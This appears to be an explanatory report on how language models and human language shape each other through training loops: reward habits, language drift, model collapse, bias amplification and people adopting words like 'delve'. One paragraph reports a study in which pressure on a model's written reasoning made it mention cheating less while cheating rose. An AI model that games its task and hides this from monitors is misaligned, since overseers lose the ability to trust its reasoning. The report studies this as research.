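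OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. But GPT-5.5, which never had that personality, used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause and removed the reward.

There is strong evidence that the Nerdy reward favoured these words and that the habit spread beyond the Nerdy setting. It is less certain how much the reused answers contributed. OpenAI found the examples but reports no comparison with a model trained without them, so GPT-5.5's use of "goblin" may have come partly from other training it shared with earlier models. The word became much more frequent, but nothing in the case indicates that it gained a new meaning.

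### When users' preferences change with the model

The compounding example assumed that a habit earns the same reward in every round. In the loop that *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* describes, users' tastes shift as well. Users pick one of K candidates in each round. The picks make up a share λ of the next model's training data, and the rest is a fixed set of reference data that the model didn't generate:

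new p(x) = (1−λ) · p_ref(x) + λ · p(x) · H(x)

p(x) is the share of output x, and H(x) is the factor by which users' choices raise or lower it. When K is large, H(x) is proportional to exp(τ·r(x)), where r(x) measures how well x matches the users' current preferences and τ is how sharply they choose. This is the reward formula from earlier in another form. Preferences then move a fraction β of the way towards the average output:

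new w = (1−β) · w + β · (average features of the new outputs)

Suppose a chatbot starts out giving playful answers 1% of the time and plain ones otherwise, with no reference data (λ = 1). Users' taste at first matches playful answers slightly better, by 0.2, with τ = 1. If their taste is fixed, the odds of a playful answer rise by 22% a round, and playful answers become the majority at round 23. If their taste instead moves a tenth of the way towards the chatbot's output each round, users mostly get used to plain answers, and the playful share peaks at 1.3% after two rounds and then declines towards zero.

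If users' preferences are fixed, they determine which output wins, however rare it is at first. If preferences change, the training signal is not stable, and the outcome also depends on what the first model happened to produce most. The paper proves that, without reference data, any output with a large enough initial lead in both the model's outputs and users' preferences eventually takes over completely, which it calls "winner lock-in".

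Reference data supplies one. The system has a single end state, which it reaches from any starting point, if

λ · (L_p + 2L_w) < 1

The constant L_p = 2e^(2τ) · (2 + e^(2τ)) bounds how strongly a change in the model carries over to the next round, and L_w = 2τ · e^(4τ) does the same for a change in preferences. Like the condition of Perdomo and colleagues, this condition requires weak influence. It is also much stricter than necessary. Even for users who choose at random (τ = 0), it requires λ to be below one sixth, although any λ below 1 would be enough in that case.

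The paper tests the theory on an image generator with ten kinds of picture and simulated users. When users at first wanted only airplanes and training used no real pictures as reference data, airplanes rose from about 10% of the output to over 95% in 20 rounds. When users wanted cats instead, the output shifted to cats. When 90% of the training data were real pictures, evenly divided among the ten kinds, the output stayed nearly even for both groups of users. When half the data were real and users wanted airplanes, four of the other kinds still made up 6–8% of the output each after 20 rounds.

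The guarantee covers none of these runs, because they used τ = 5, which would require λ to be below about one in ten billion. Reference data therefore seems to help far more than the theorem guarantees, but developers can't use the theorem to work out how much they need.

The runs are also a poor test of changing preferences. With β set to 0.01, at least 82% of the users' original taste remained after 20 rounds, so the airplanes won mainly because the researchers had specified users who wanted airplanes. The lock-in persisted when the researchers varied β. The theory gives good reason to think that ratings are an unreliable guide once the system has shaped the raters' tastes. A simulation cannot show how fast real users' tastes change, or whether they move towards a chatbot's style or away from it.

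### Why rewarding success does not hold word meanings in place

User ratings at least come from people who read the system's text. Reinforcement learning often rewards an outcome instead, such as winning a negotiation or completing a booking, and the text matters only for how it affects that outcome.

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, built a translation game to measure how a model's language changes under reward training. One model translated a French sentence into English, and a second translated that English into German. The first model's reward depended only on the probability the second model assigned to the correct German sentence. Both models had already learned from human translations, so the intermediate text began as real English.

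The researchers scored each translation by its overlap with a human one, on a scale called BLEU that runs from 0 to 100.

| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the German writer trains | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both train, with a reward for the German | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both train, with an added reward for fluent English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both train, with added rewards for fluent English and for matching a picture | 23.65 | 27.87 |

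Rewarding only the German improved it but made the English incoherent, with messages like "a old teaching black watching on the table table table". One model began to write "punk" in 15 of the 35 test sentences where the human English had "child", although "punk" never referred to a child in the training data. The second model still translated these messages with the German word for child.

The reward permits this because it depends on the two models using the same code, and any code will work. Suppose the first model swaps "punk" and "child" in everything it writes, and the second swaps them back when it reads. Every German sentence comes out as before, so the reward is identical. The same is true of any other one-to-one swap of words. The training starts from English, but the reward for the German doesn't correct the models if they drift away from English. This is concept drift for a person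 who reads the messages or a classifier trained on ordinary English.

A reward for fluency helps only partly, because it makes the messages look like English but a fluent sentence can still mean the wrong thing. The researchers give the example of two models using a sentence about democracy to mean two elephants and a lion. The picture reward works better because it ties the words to something outside the game. The researchers saw no swaps like "punk" when they used it.

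The models did not need to drift to succeed. Training only the model that wrote German, with the English left unchanged, gave about three quarters of the improvement that joint training did. The version with both added rewards produced the best German, and its English was much closer to the human translations than the English of the version with neither reward.

These were small models, and the effect could be weaker in a large modern one, but other researchers have found it in other settings. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes dialogue agents that slowly lose grammar and meaning as training makes them better at their task. In *NeLLCom-Lex* (2025), agents learned a human vocabulary and then adapted it through reinforcement learning. The vocabulary as a whole stayed human-like in its variety and informativeness, but the meanings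 of individual words moved away from the human ones in every condition, so a check on overall statistics could miss the change.

A more direct check is to give the same messages to a person. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) measures what it calls pragmatic drift by how much better the agents understand one another than a human listener understands them. In the extreme case the agents are almost always right and the human does no better than chance.

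Applying the reward to a model's written reasoning can also make that reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model does. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning, terms related to cheating on the task became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before.

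## Model-generated text that returns as training data

Text written by one model can influence later models without anyone rewarding it, as may have happened with the references to goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. Text can also return indirectly, when people publish chatbot output online and developers collect those web pages for the next training set.

### How much of the web is machine-written

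For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran about 490,000 English-language pages from the Common Crawl web archive through the Open Pangram detector. In a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was over a third. In early 2026, about 9% of .com pages showed these signs, compared with 5% of .org pages and 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

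The detector flags some human pages as AI-generated and misses some AI pages. It flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, and most of those were presumably false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1% of human pages and catches every AI page, a reading of 10% means a true share of about 9%. If it has the same false alarm rate but catches only 80% of AI pages, the true share is about 11%. Errors of this size therefore change the overall figure fairly little, but the detector could miss much more of the text that newer models write or that people have reworked.

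The synthetic fraction λ, the share of a training set that a model generated, could be far above or far below the web's 10%. Pew counted every page equally, whereas developers discard some pages, repeat others, and add books and code. A page that a person drafted and a chatbot edited counts as AI-written in Pew's figures, although much of its content may be human. Developers also add generated text on purpose. Microsoft's Phi-3, for example, relied heavily on text from larger models (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026, *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*).

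### How rare content disappears

Model collapse occurs when models trained repeatedly on model-generated data lose rare content and eventually degrade. It can begin by chance alone. Suppose people use a word in a certain sense 1% of the time, and a model reproduces that share exactly. If the next training set contains 100 uses of the word, all from the model, there is a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance that none has the rare sense. A model that learned exactly the shares in that set would never use the sense, and generated data alone could not restore it. If the sense survives the first round, it can still disappear in a later one, and the probability that it is gone after ten rounds is over 80%.

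With 1,000 uses instead of 100, the chance of losing the sense in the first round is only about 1 in 23,000. But larger samples just move the problem to rarer content. A sense that people use once in 100,000 times still has a 37% chance of being absent from 100,000 uses. (Real language models rarely give anything a probability of exactly zero, so a missing sense usually fades instead of vanishing at once.)

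The settings for generating text can remove rare content faster than chance does. Developers often run a model at a temperature below 1, which favours its likelier choices. At a temperature of 0.8, two words with probabilities of 99% and 1% would instead have probabilities of 99.7% and 0.3%. A low temperature always makes the rarer word less common, whereas chance sometimes makes it more common.

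The best-known demonstration is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), by Shumailov and colleagues. When each model trained indiscriminately on its predecessors' output, rare content disappeared irreversibly, and language models were repeating phrases within ten rounds. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023), Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf trained models on logical expressions, which a program can check for correctness. The output stayed correct but became less diverse, and the size of the decline depended on the share of generated data.

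The effect of training on model-generated text depends heavily on whether that text replaces the older data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) kept the original human data, added each round's generated text to it, and found that the errors stayed bounded.

The rare word sense shows why. If each round's 100 generated uses replace the last, the share of the sense moves up or down by about one percentage point a round, and after ten rounds it is typically about three points from where it started. If the uses accumulate, the first generated batch makes up half of the pool, the second a third and the third a quarter, so each batch moves the share less than the one before. The variance that all these batches add is

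1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 − 1 ≈ 0.64

times the variance from a single replaced batch. The typical distance from the starting share therefore never exceeds 0.8 points, however many rounds there are. The original human examples also stay in the pool, so the sense cannot disappear from it. However, the training set gets larger every round. A developer who can afford to train only on a fixed-size sample from the pool loses some of this protection.

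### Fast and slow collapse

Some of the fastest collapses may come from a software setting, the random seed. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) had a small language model, StableLM-2-1.6B, continue thousands of Wikipedia passages. They trained a fresh copy of the base model on 2,100 of the continuations, and repeated this for three rounds. Their main measure, the share of four-word sequences that were unique, fell from 0.98 to 0.15 when the seed was set to 42 in every round, but ended at 0.95 when each round used a new seed.

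The program that ran the model, vLLM, chooses each token (a word or part of a word) by drawing a random number for every token in the vocabulary and picking the one with the highest ratio of probability to random number. When a whole batch of requests shares one seed, every request gets the same random numbers at the same step, so the same tokens, those with small random numbers, turn up in unrelated texts. Training on those texts makes these tokens more likely. If the next round uses the same seed, the same tokens get small numbers again and are picked more often.

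Seven of the eight models in Liu and Han's study lost most of their diversity under the repeated seed, and all seven kept it when each request had its own seed. The repetition also became encoded in the weights. After three rounds with the repeated seed, StableLM-2-1.6B put one phrase in every text, and that phrase still opened 46% of the texts when each request had its own seed.

Separate seeds did not prevent all deterioration. Five models drifted slowly, and over three rounds their perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable their text is to another model, rose by at least a third and at most doubled. The other three became incoherent, but their nonsense varied, so their diversity scores stayed high and monitoring only repetition would have missed the problem.

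It is unclear how much of the earlier evidence for rapid collapse a shared seed explains. Liu and Han found signs of one in the data from one published study, where three quarters of the texts in one round occurred 54 to 60 times each, but did not check the other studies. Their own models had only 1 to 4 billion parameters, and the effect did not appear at a temperature of 0.7.

When collapse is slower, rare constructions disappear first. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran ten rounds of self-training with LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, using 50,000 generated passages per round and no new human text, and tracked 50 grammatical constructions. In the LLaMA-2 runs, the rarest quarter of the constructions kept only 32% of its original diversity, measured as entropy, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions,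 lasted about four rounds on average, while basic sentence patterns lasted almost nine. Irregular English verb forms became 43% less common. By the third round, the models had begun to write "wringed" for "wrung", but they still mostly used "went" in the tenth.

Guo and colleagues generated most of this text at a temperature of 0.8, which probably contributed to the loss. They also tested two filters that each discarded 30% of the passages. Discarding passages at random only made the training set smaller and did not help. The other filter used a larger model to judge quality, keeping the passages that model scored highest on tests of whether a reader could recover and summarise their content. This filter limited the loss of irregular verbs to 15% and preserved the regular relation between sentence structure and meaning, which models trained on unfiltered text lost.

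### How human text pulls a model back

Hardt analyses what happens when new human text arrives in every round. Let P* be the probabilities of each next word in human text, and P(t) the model's probabilities in round t. If a share λ of the next training set comes from the current model, and training reproduces its data exactly, then

P(t+1) = (1−λ)·P* + λ·P(t)

Subtracting P* from both sides gives

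P(t+1) − P* = λ · (P(t) − P*)

Human text stays fixed here, and each round multiplies the model's distance from it by λ. Suppose people use a phrase once per 1,000 sentences and the first model uses it 11 times, a gap of 10. After three rounds at λ = 0.35, 0.35³ or 4% of the gap remains, and the model uses the phrase about 1.4 times per 1,000 sentences. At λ = 0.9, 73% of the gap remains, and the model uses the phrase 8.3 times.

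The gap eventually closes even if the share of human text shrinks over time, as long as the sum of the shares grows without limit. This happens, for example, when human text makes up a half, then a third, then a quarter of successive training sets, and so on. If the shares are instead a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, they add up to only 1, and 29% of the gap never closes.

Recovery is slower if developers keep all the old data, because new human text is then a smaller part of the whole. If each round adds r units of human text and g units of generated text, the gap remaining after t rounds is roughly proportional to t^(−r/(r+g)) when t is large. The table shows how much of the original gap remains when the starting pool is the same size as one round's additions.

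| Human share of new text | Old data | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | replaced | 4% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 65% | kept | 44% | 23% | 6% |
| 10% | replaced | 73% | 35% | under 0.01% |
| 10% | kept | 90% | 81% | 66% |

Keeping old data protects rare content from being lost by chance, but it also preserves a chatbot's verbal habits if the starting pool already contains them. Gerstgrasser and colleagues began with human data, so their starting pool had no such habits.

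### Why the theorem and the experiments differ

Hardt's theorem assumes unlimited data and so leaves out sampling error, which is why it seems to contradict the collapse experiments. At λ = 1, the formula gives P(t+1) = P(t), so a model trained entirely on its own output would never change, but such models deteriorated in the experiments.

With finite samples, random errors build up as they did for the approval scores, with λ in place of b. Human text limits the typical error to about 1.07 times the error from a single round at λ = 0.35, and 2.3 times at λ = 0.9. Human text can also bring back word senses that a model has lost. If a sense makes up 1% of human uses of a word, it has a 48% chance of reappearing in any given round when 65 of the round's 100 uses come from people, and about a 10% chance when only ten do.

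Researchers disagree about how much human text is enough to prevent model collapse. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) cites a proof that any constant share of real data keeps a model's divergence from human text within a bound. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) describes small, fixed shares as insufficient, and Briesch and colleagues found that fresh data slowed the loss of diversity but didn't stop it. These results are compatible, because a bounded divergence can still be too large to tolerate, and a slow approach to a bound looks like continuing decline in a short experiment. Researchers also mean different things by "collapse", and Guo and colleagues cite a count of eight definitions.

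Hardt's theorem about language models also assumes that human text stays the same. Human usage might instead change by a steady amount each round, for example while a new sense of "agent" spreads. In that case, if each batch replaces the last, the model lags behind human usage as the approval scores lagged behind readers' tastes, by about one and a half rounds at λ = 0.35 and ten at λ = 0.9. If all the data accumulate, the delay keeps growing because both the old text and the newly generated text repeat earlier usage. After ten rounds, the model would be about seven rounds behind at λ = 0.35 and nine at λ = 0.9. If people also adopt the model's words, new human text depends on the model too.

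### When errors all point the same way

Random errors partly cancel, but a mistake can also produce evidence for more mistakes of the same kind. An early case is NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, which Carnegie Mellon University started in 2010. NELL read web pages, sorted phrases into categories, and used the sorted phrases to find more. Steve Lohr reported in *The New York Times* in 2010 that NELL had put "Internet cookies" in the category of baked goods. Because people write about deleting cookies, NELL then classified other things that people delete, such as computer files, as baked goods too. The researchers had to correct the category by hand. People had written the text NELL read, and only NELL's labels returned as training data.

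People can push a loop in one direction by choosing which outputs to publish or keep. Suppose their choices multiply a rare phrase's frequency by m before the generated text returns as training data. Replacing H(x) with m in the formula for training on users' picks shows that the phrase settles at (1−λ)/(1−λm) times the human rate if λm is below 1. With m = 1.5, that is 1.4 times the human rate at λ = 0.35 and four times at λ = 0.6. For the same m, if λ is above two thirds, the phrase spreads until it is no longer rare. Therefore, when people select the outputs, a constant supply of human text does not guarantee that the model returns to human usage or even stays close to it.

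Users also influence the data by leaving. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) simulates a model that serves one group of users better than another, so the second group contributes less and less data. The simulation started with 3,000 left-leaning and 2,000 right-leaning US news articles and reduced the left-leaning share each round. A classifier then judged the political leaning of the model's continuations of 1,000 articles from a balanced test set. In the runs below, each round continued training Llama-3.1-8B from the previous round's weights.

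| After three rounds | At the start | Trained on generated text | Trained on human text with the same changing mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning continuations | 55.9% | 71.4% | 59.8% |
| Coherence, from 0 to 3 | 2.54 | 2.25 | 2.58 |
| Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 58.2% | 56.5% | 58.4% |

The comparison with human text suggests that the changing mix of articles accounts for only about 4 points of the 15.5-point increase in right-leaning continuations, and that training on generated text accounts for most of the rest. When Wang and colleagues retrained the original base model in each round, the share of right-leaning continuations rose less than before with generated text, to about 65%, and slightly more than before with human text, to 61%. In every run, the left-leaning share of articles fell on a fixed schedule, regardless of how well the model performed. The study therefore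 shows what could happen if a group of users left, but it does not test whether poor service would make them leave.

Generated data reduced another kind of bias, the gap in accuracy between easy and hard mathematics questions. Keeping the old data made the gap narrow less and helped preserve mathematical ability, so part of the narrowing may have come from the model getting worse at the easy questions.

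In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) give a clearer example of bias falling as ability declines. They repeatedly trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on biographies it had generated of people in 28 professions, and measured how unequally it recognised the professions of men and women. When each generated biography began with the opening of a real one, the bias score rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over five rounds, and the MMLU score fell from 42% to 32%. When the prompt instead contained three complete biographies as examples, the bias score rose to 18.8 by the second round and then fell to 13.5 by the fifth. By then the model scored 25% on MMLU, no better than guessing on its four-option questions.

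Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of collapse appear. They base this partly on perplexity, which improved throughout. But they measured perplexity on each round's own training data, so the improvement may only mean that the generated text was becoming easier to predict. The first round is better evidence, because with real openings the bias score rose from 13.2 to 15.8 while the MMLU score hardly changed. However, the model was very small, and its bias scores fluctuated from round to round.

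Some remedies reduced these effects. When Proskurina and colleagues restarted from the base model in each round and kept the real openings, the bias score ended at 17.9 instead of 19.4, and the MMLU score at 39% instead of 32%. Wang and colleagues found that keeping the old data slowed both the growth of political bias and the loss of coherence. Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification*, an earlier study with GPT-2, found that none of three methods stopped political bias from growing, even when they controlled collapse. One of the three was accumulating data, which can average out random errors but only dilutes a consistent bias.

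Wang and colleagues also tried to counter the amplification of bias directly. Their method generates several answers to each prompt and favours those that are well written and share the prompt's political leaning. It also generates and selects more data for the group that is shrinking. They report that the method reduced the amplification. As with NELL, someone had to decide what the data should look like, and the developer has to know which bias to correct.

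### When models train on one another

Generated text on the web comes from many models, so a change in one model can pass through others before it returns to the first. Wei and colleagues represent this as a network in which each model amplifies or damps the changes it receives. Suppose two models take all their generated data from each other, and one multiplies a small change by 1.5 while the other multiplies it by 0.5. The change returns to the first model at 0.75 times its original size, so it dies out over repeated circuits. If the factors were 1.5 and 0.8, it would grow by a fifth on every circuit. The theory also suggests that exchanging data makes models more alike. Wei and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data and small images, but not on text.

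Human selection can also backfire when models train on each other's outputs. A single model trained on the outputs people prefer normally moves towards those preferences. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) trained two image generators, one for users who preferred warm colours and one for users who preferred cool ones. Adding 2,000 human-selected images per round to the first model's training data helped it satisfy its own users when no more than 30% of the generated data it trained on came from the other model. Above that share, adding selected images made it worse at satisfying them, because many of the images reflected the opposite taste.

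It is not yet clear whether this happens with language models. Zhang and colleagues also took two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, one for summarising long articles and one for paraphrasing short texts, and trained each only on the other's data. Each got better at handling the other's kind of text, but its performance on its own task hardly changed.

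## How people take up a model's words and ideas

The calculations for model-generated training data assumed that human text stays fixed and counteracts a model's drift. But human text also changes if people pick up the model's vocabulary. Word counts from published writing are weak evidence of this, because a chatbot may have written or edited the text. For example, a scientist who never says "delve" can publish an abstract containing it. Unscripted speech is better evidence because speakers choose their own words.

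### Measuring a model's words in speech

*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough study of speech. Its July 2026 version covers podcasts up to April 2026.

The researchers first worked out which words ChatGPT overused. They had GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo polish, improve or clarify scientific abstracts, and compared the share of abstracts containing each word before and after. The score is a log odds ratio:

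score = ln( p_model / (1 − p_model) ) − ln( p_human / (1 − p_human) )

For example, a word that appears in 1% of the original abstracts and 20% of the rewritten ones scores about 3.2. "Delve" had the highest score, above 4, so rewriting multiplied its odds of appearing by more than 50. Nobody knows which models and instructions people used, so the final score is the median over 1,000 random weightings of the models and instructions.

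The researchers started with 1.4 million English podcast episodes published since 2017. They kept 824,634 of them, or 737,083 hours, in which at least two people took turns and an audio classifier rated the speech as spontaneous. They transcribed every episode with the same software because YouTube's own transcripts had shown an odd jump in "um" around May 2020, probably due to a change in YouTube's transcription model.

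The synthetic control method estimates how common a word would have been without ChatGPT, so that an existing trend is not mistaken for an effect of ChatGPT, as it would be in a plain before-and-after comparison. The estimate is a weighted average of other words' frequencies, chosen to match the word's own frequency before the release. Suppose a word appears in 2.0%, 2.2% and 2.4% of episodes in three periods before the release, while one comparison word appears in 1.0%, 1.4% and 1.8% and another stays at 3.0%. An equal average of the two comparison words matches the first word in all three periods. If the comparison words then appear in 2.2% and 3.0% of episodes after the release, the predicted figure for the first word is 2.6%. An actual figure of 3.9% would be 50% above the prediction.

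For each word, Yakura and colleagues chose the 100 comparison words whose use had changed most similarly over the six years before ChatGPT's release, then computed the blend of them that best matched the word's use in that period. They excluded the 20 words closest in meaning, because someone who takes up "delve" may drop "explore". They also excluded words that ChatGPT noticeably overused or underused.

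| Podcasts | "Delve" 13–18 months after the release | "Delve" in the last six months recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| General sample | +9% | −35% |

The percentages are differences from the synthetic control. The 44% rise has a 95% interval of 22% to 63%. The researchers repeated the analysis for each of the 100 comparison words, treating each as if ChatGPT had favoured it. None departed from its own synthetic control as sharply as "delve" did, which gives the lowest p-value the test allows, 1/101. The rises in education and business are less certain (p = 0.06 and 0.04), and in sports podcasts "delve" was 7% below its control.

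The effect extended beyond "delve". Of the 36 words in the top 1% of scores, 28 became more common relative to their controls and eight became less common. The average change in trend amounts to a rise of about 11% after 18 months, so "delve" rose much more than average. Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed elevated after use of "delve" had fallen. Words that ChatGPT underused did not become rarer in speech.

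ChatGPT might also have amplified words that were already coming into fashion. To test this, Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had been released in each of 28 earlier months, and found almost no change in the words' trends at any of those dates. The main remaining weakness is that ChatGPT could have affected the comparison words too. The podcasts also can't show whether speakers encountered the words in a chatbot's answers, in other people's edited writing or in conversation.

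### A chatbot's words after the chat has ended

An experiment with 496 people in the same study tested direct exposure. Each person played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers had told the chatbot to use one randomly chosen word from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup". After each round, the player described the picture aloud, using the chatbot's word 61% of the time and its synonym 17% of the time.

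The players then spent three minutes on arithmetic and pattern puzzles before describing new pictures without the chatbot. They still used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and its synonym 23% of the time. When they had to choose between the two words, they picked the chatbot's 63% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

Random assignment makes this strong evidence that a chatbot's wording causes people to change theirs, at least for a few minutes. It is weaker evidence of lasting changes in vocabulary. The players already knew both words, and they were describing the new pictures for a supposed future player of the same game, so it made some sense to keep using the game's terms. The effect is about as large as in studies of conversations between people, but a chatbot is unusual because its word habits reach millions of people at once.

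### Other speech, news and academic writing

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) are more cautious about the cause in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*. They compared equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022 from 17 science and technology podcasts, 22.1 million words in total. Words that chatbots overuse became about 23% more frequent on average, while their synonyms rose by 3%, which was not statistically significant. "Delve" rose by 47%, close to Yakura and colleagues' estimate, but it went from roughly 30 uses to 50, too few to rule out chance. The mix of speech also changed, because Lex Fridman's podcast supplied 2.25 million words in the first period and 3.61 million in the second.

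Anderson and colleagues point out that many of these words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. "Realm" and "crucial", which chatbots also overuse, became significantly rarer in the podcasts they studied. They therefore leave open whether chatbots caused the rise, amplified it or had nothing to do with it. The synthetic controls largely deal with the objection about existing trends, since each control follows the same earlier trend as its word. Something else in late 2022 could still have made these words more common, but it would have had to do so specifically for words that ChatGPT overuses.

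The pattern extends beyond English. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) gave GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences per language and compared its continuations with the real ones. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's continuations and 16 of the human ones. The model overused verbs with this meaning in 24 of the 34 languages.

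Juzek then counted each language's 20 most overused words in real news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became 15.1% more frequent on average, while comparison words became 4.5% less frequent. The change varied widely by language, with increases of 89% in Romanian and 25% in English but decreases of 33% in Persian and 30% in Japanese. The collection doesn't record which outlets the sentences came from, so changes in the mix of outlets could explain some of this. Chatbots may also have helped write the news, so the rise doesn't show that journalists adopted the words.

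Academic writing shows the largest swings. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) counted words in 14,262 papers from CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction.

| Uses per 10,000 words | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "delve" | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| "underscore" | 0.12 | 0.83 | 1.23 |

The word "delve" became nine times as frequent and then fell back to its earlier frequency. The rise was almost as large in papers that never mentioned language models (0.59 in 2024), so quotations from chatbots can't account for it.

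Use of the word "underscore" kept rising in CHI papers, but in science and technology podcasts it fell relative to its synthetic control. This is what we would expect if language models put the word into papers and people didn't start saying it. A rise in written text can therefore badly overstate how much people have taken up a word.

### Why "delve" fell

Authors may have begun to avoid "delve" once it became known as a sign of ChatGPT. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve", "intricate" and similar words started to fall in abstracts on the preprint server arXiv in April 2024, just after researchers publicly singled them out. "Significant", which ChatGPT also overuses, kept rising. Few readers would find such an ordinary word suspicious, and the paper that pointed out its overuse had received far less attention.

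The other explanation is that newer models produce "delve" less often. An earlier study had attributed the fall to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that the fall began too early for GPT-4o to have caused it. Their argument counts against GPT-4o, but not against a switch to an earlier model. When Yakura and colleagues had models revise arXiv abstracts, GPT-3.5-turbo multiplied the odds of "delve" by about 380, and GPT-4-turbo, available in preview from November 2023, by about 100. Authors who switched to GPT-4-turbo would have used "delve" less without meaning to.

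*Beyond Via* (Geng, Dong and Poibeau, 2026) adds evidence that changes of model show up in published writing. The researchers had models from several companies rewrite 2,000 abstracts from 2022, and the newer models had largely stopped using "delve" and "intricate". In real abstracts, "together" first became rarer and then quickly more common, which matches the difference between older and newer models. Authors had no obvious reason to avoid "together" and then return to it.

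Both explanations are probably right, but for different parts of the fall. Avoidance better explains why the fall began when it did and why it affected the words that had been pointed out. The later models help explain why "delve" has stayed rare in papers. GPT-4o still multiplied the odds of "delve" by about 40, so a switch to GPT-4o would have removed most of the excess without bringing the word back to normal. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the first of the tested models to use it less than people do, with an odds ratio of 0.7.

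People's avoidance of words that models overuse is more important in speech than in writing, because no model edits a spontaneous remark. The use of "delve" in podcasts peaked around mid-2024 and then declined, although the models people were using still overused it.

The frequency of common words can change without anyone avoiding them. Geng and colleagues found that "the" and "of" became less frequent in arXiv abstracts, and most of the models they tested use both words less than people do. "Of" also became less frequent in CHI papers.

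### Changed frequencies and changed senses

None of these studies shows that a word's meaning changed. Juzek says existing work on AI-associated words concerns "prevalence rather than meaning". Yakura and colleagues counted the episodes that contained a word in any sense, and their experiment used pairs of synonyms.

Two words in the podcasts may well have changed meaning. "Prompt" became more common after 2022 as people began to talk about instructing chatbots. "Align" rose by 37% in the podcasts Anderson and colleagues studied, perhaps because people were discussing how to align AI with human values. But in both cases people needed a word for a new subject, as customers did when they called an automated assistant their "agent", and didn't copy an unusual sense from a model's output.

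Yakura and colleagues probably collected enough podcasts for researchers to test whether words have changed meaning, at least words as common as "align", if the researchers also tracked suitable control words.

A rise in a word's frequency alone is input drift for most language systems, but it can cause concept drift for a program that detects machine-written text, because the right answer depends on who uses the word. Suppose "delve" appears in one in 1,000 human abstracts, and a model has edited a tenth of all abstracts. With GPT-3.5-turbo's odds ratio of 380, the word appears in about 28% of the edited abstracts, and 97% of abstracts containing it are edited. With GPT-5's ratio of 0.7, only 7% of abstracts containing it are edited, which is less than the 10% of all abstracts, so the word is slight evidence against machine editing. Kosch and colleagues found similar decay in a published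 list of 17 marker words. Eleven had more than doubled in CHI papers by 2024, but only six were still at double their old level in 2026.

### A loop in which people and models both move

Two equations illustrate what happens when people adopt a model's words and the next model learns from people. The numbers are invented. Let m be the model's uses of a word per million words, and h people's. Again, λ is the synthetic fraction of the training text, c is the extra use that other parts of training add each round (a reward for a certain style, for example), and κ is how far people move towards the model's rate:

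m′ = λm + (1−λ)h + c

h′ = (1−κ)h + κm

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the gap between them:

m′ − h′ = (λ−κ)(m − h) + c

The gap therefore settles at c/(1−λ+κ). With λ = 0.5 and c = 10, if people never adopt the word (κ = 0), the model settles at 20 uses above a fixed human rate. If κ = 0.05, the gap settles at 18.2, but people move 5% of that distance toward the model's rate every round, so human and model use both rise by about 0.9 uses per round.

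The table starts both rates at 10 and removes the training bias c after round 10.

| Round | Model, if people never adopt the word | Model, if κ = 0.05 | People, if κ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 29.4 | 30.8 | 12.9 |
| 10 | 30.0 | 35.6 | 17.4 |
| 15 | 10.6 | 19.4 | 19.1 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 19.1 | 19.1 |

If people never adopt the word, fixing the training brings the model back to the old human rate. If they do adopt it, the fix only stops the rise. The human and model rates both settle at 19.1, and from then on nothing in the data shows that the normal rate was once 10. A developer who compared the model with current human text at round 20 would find no difference.

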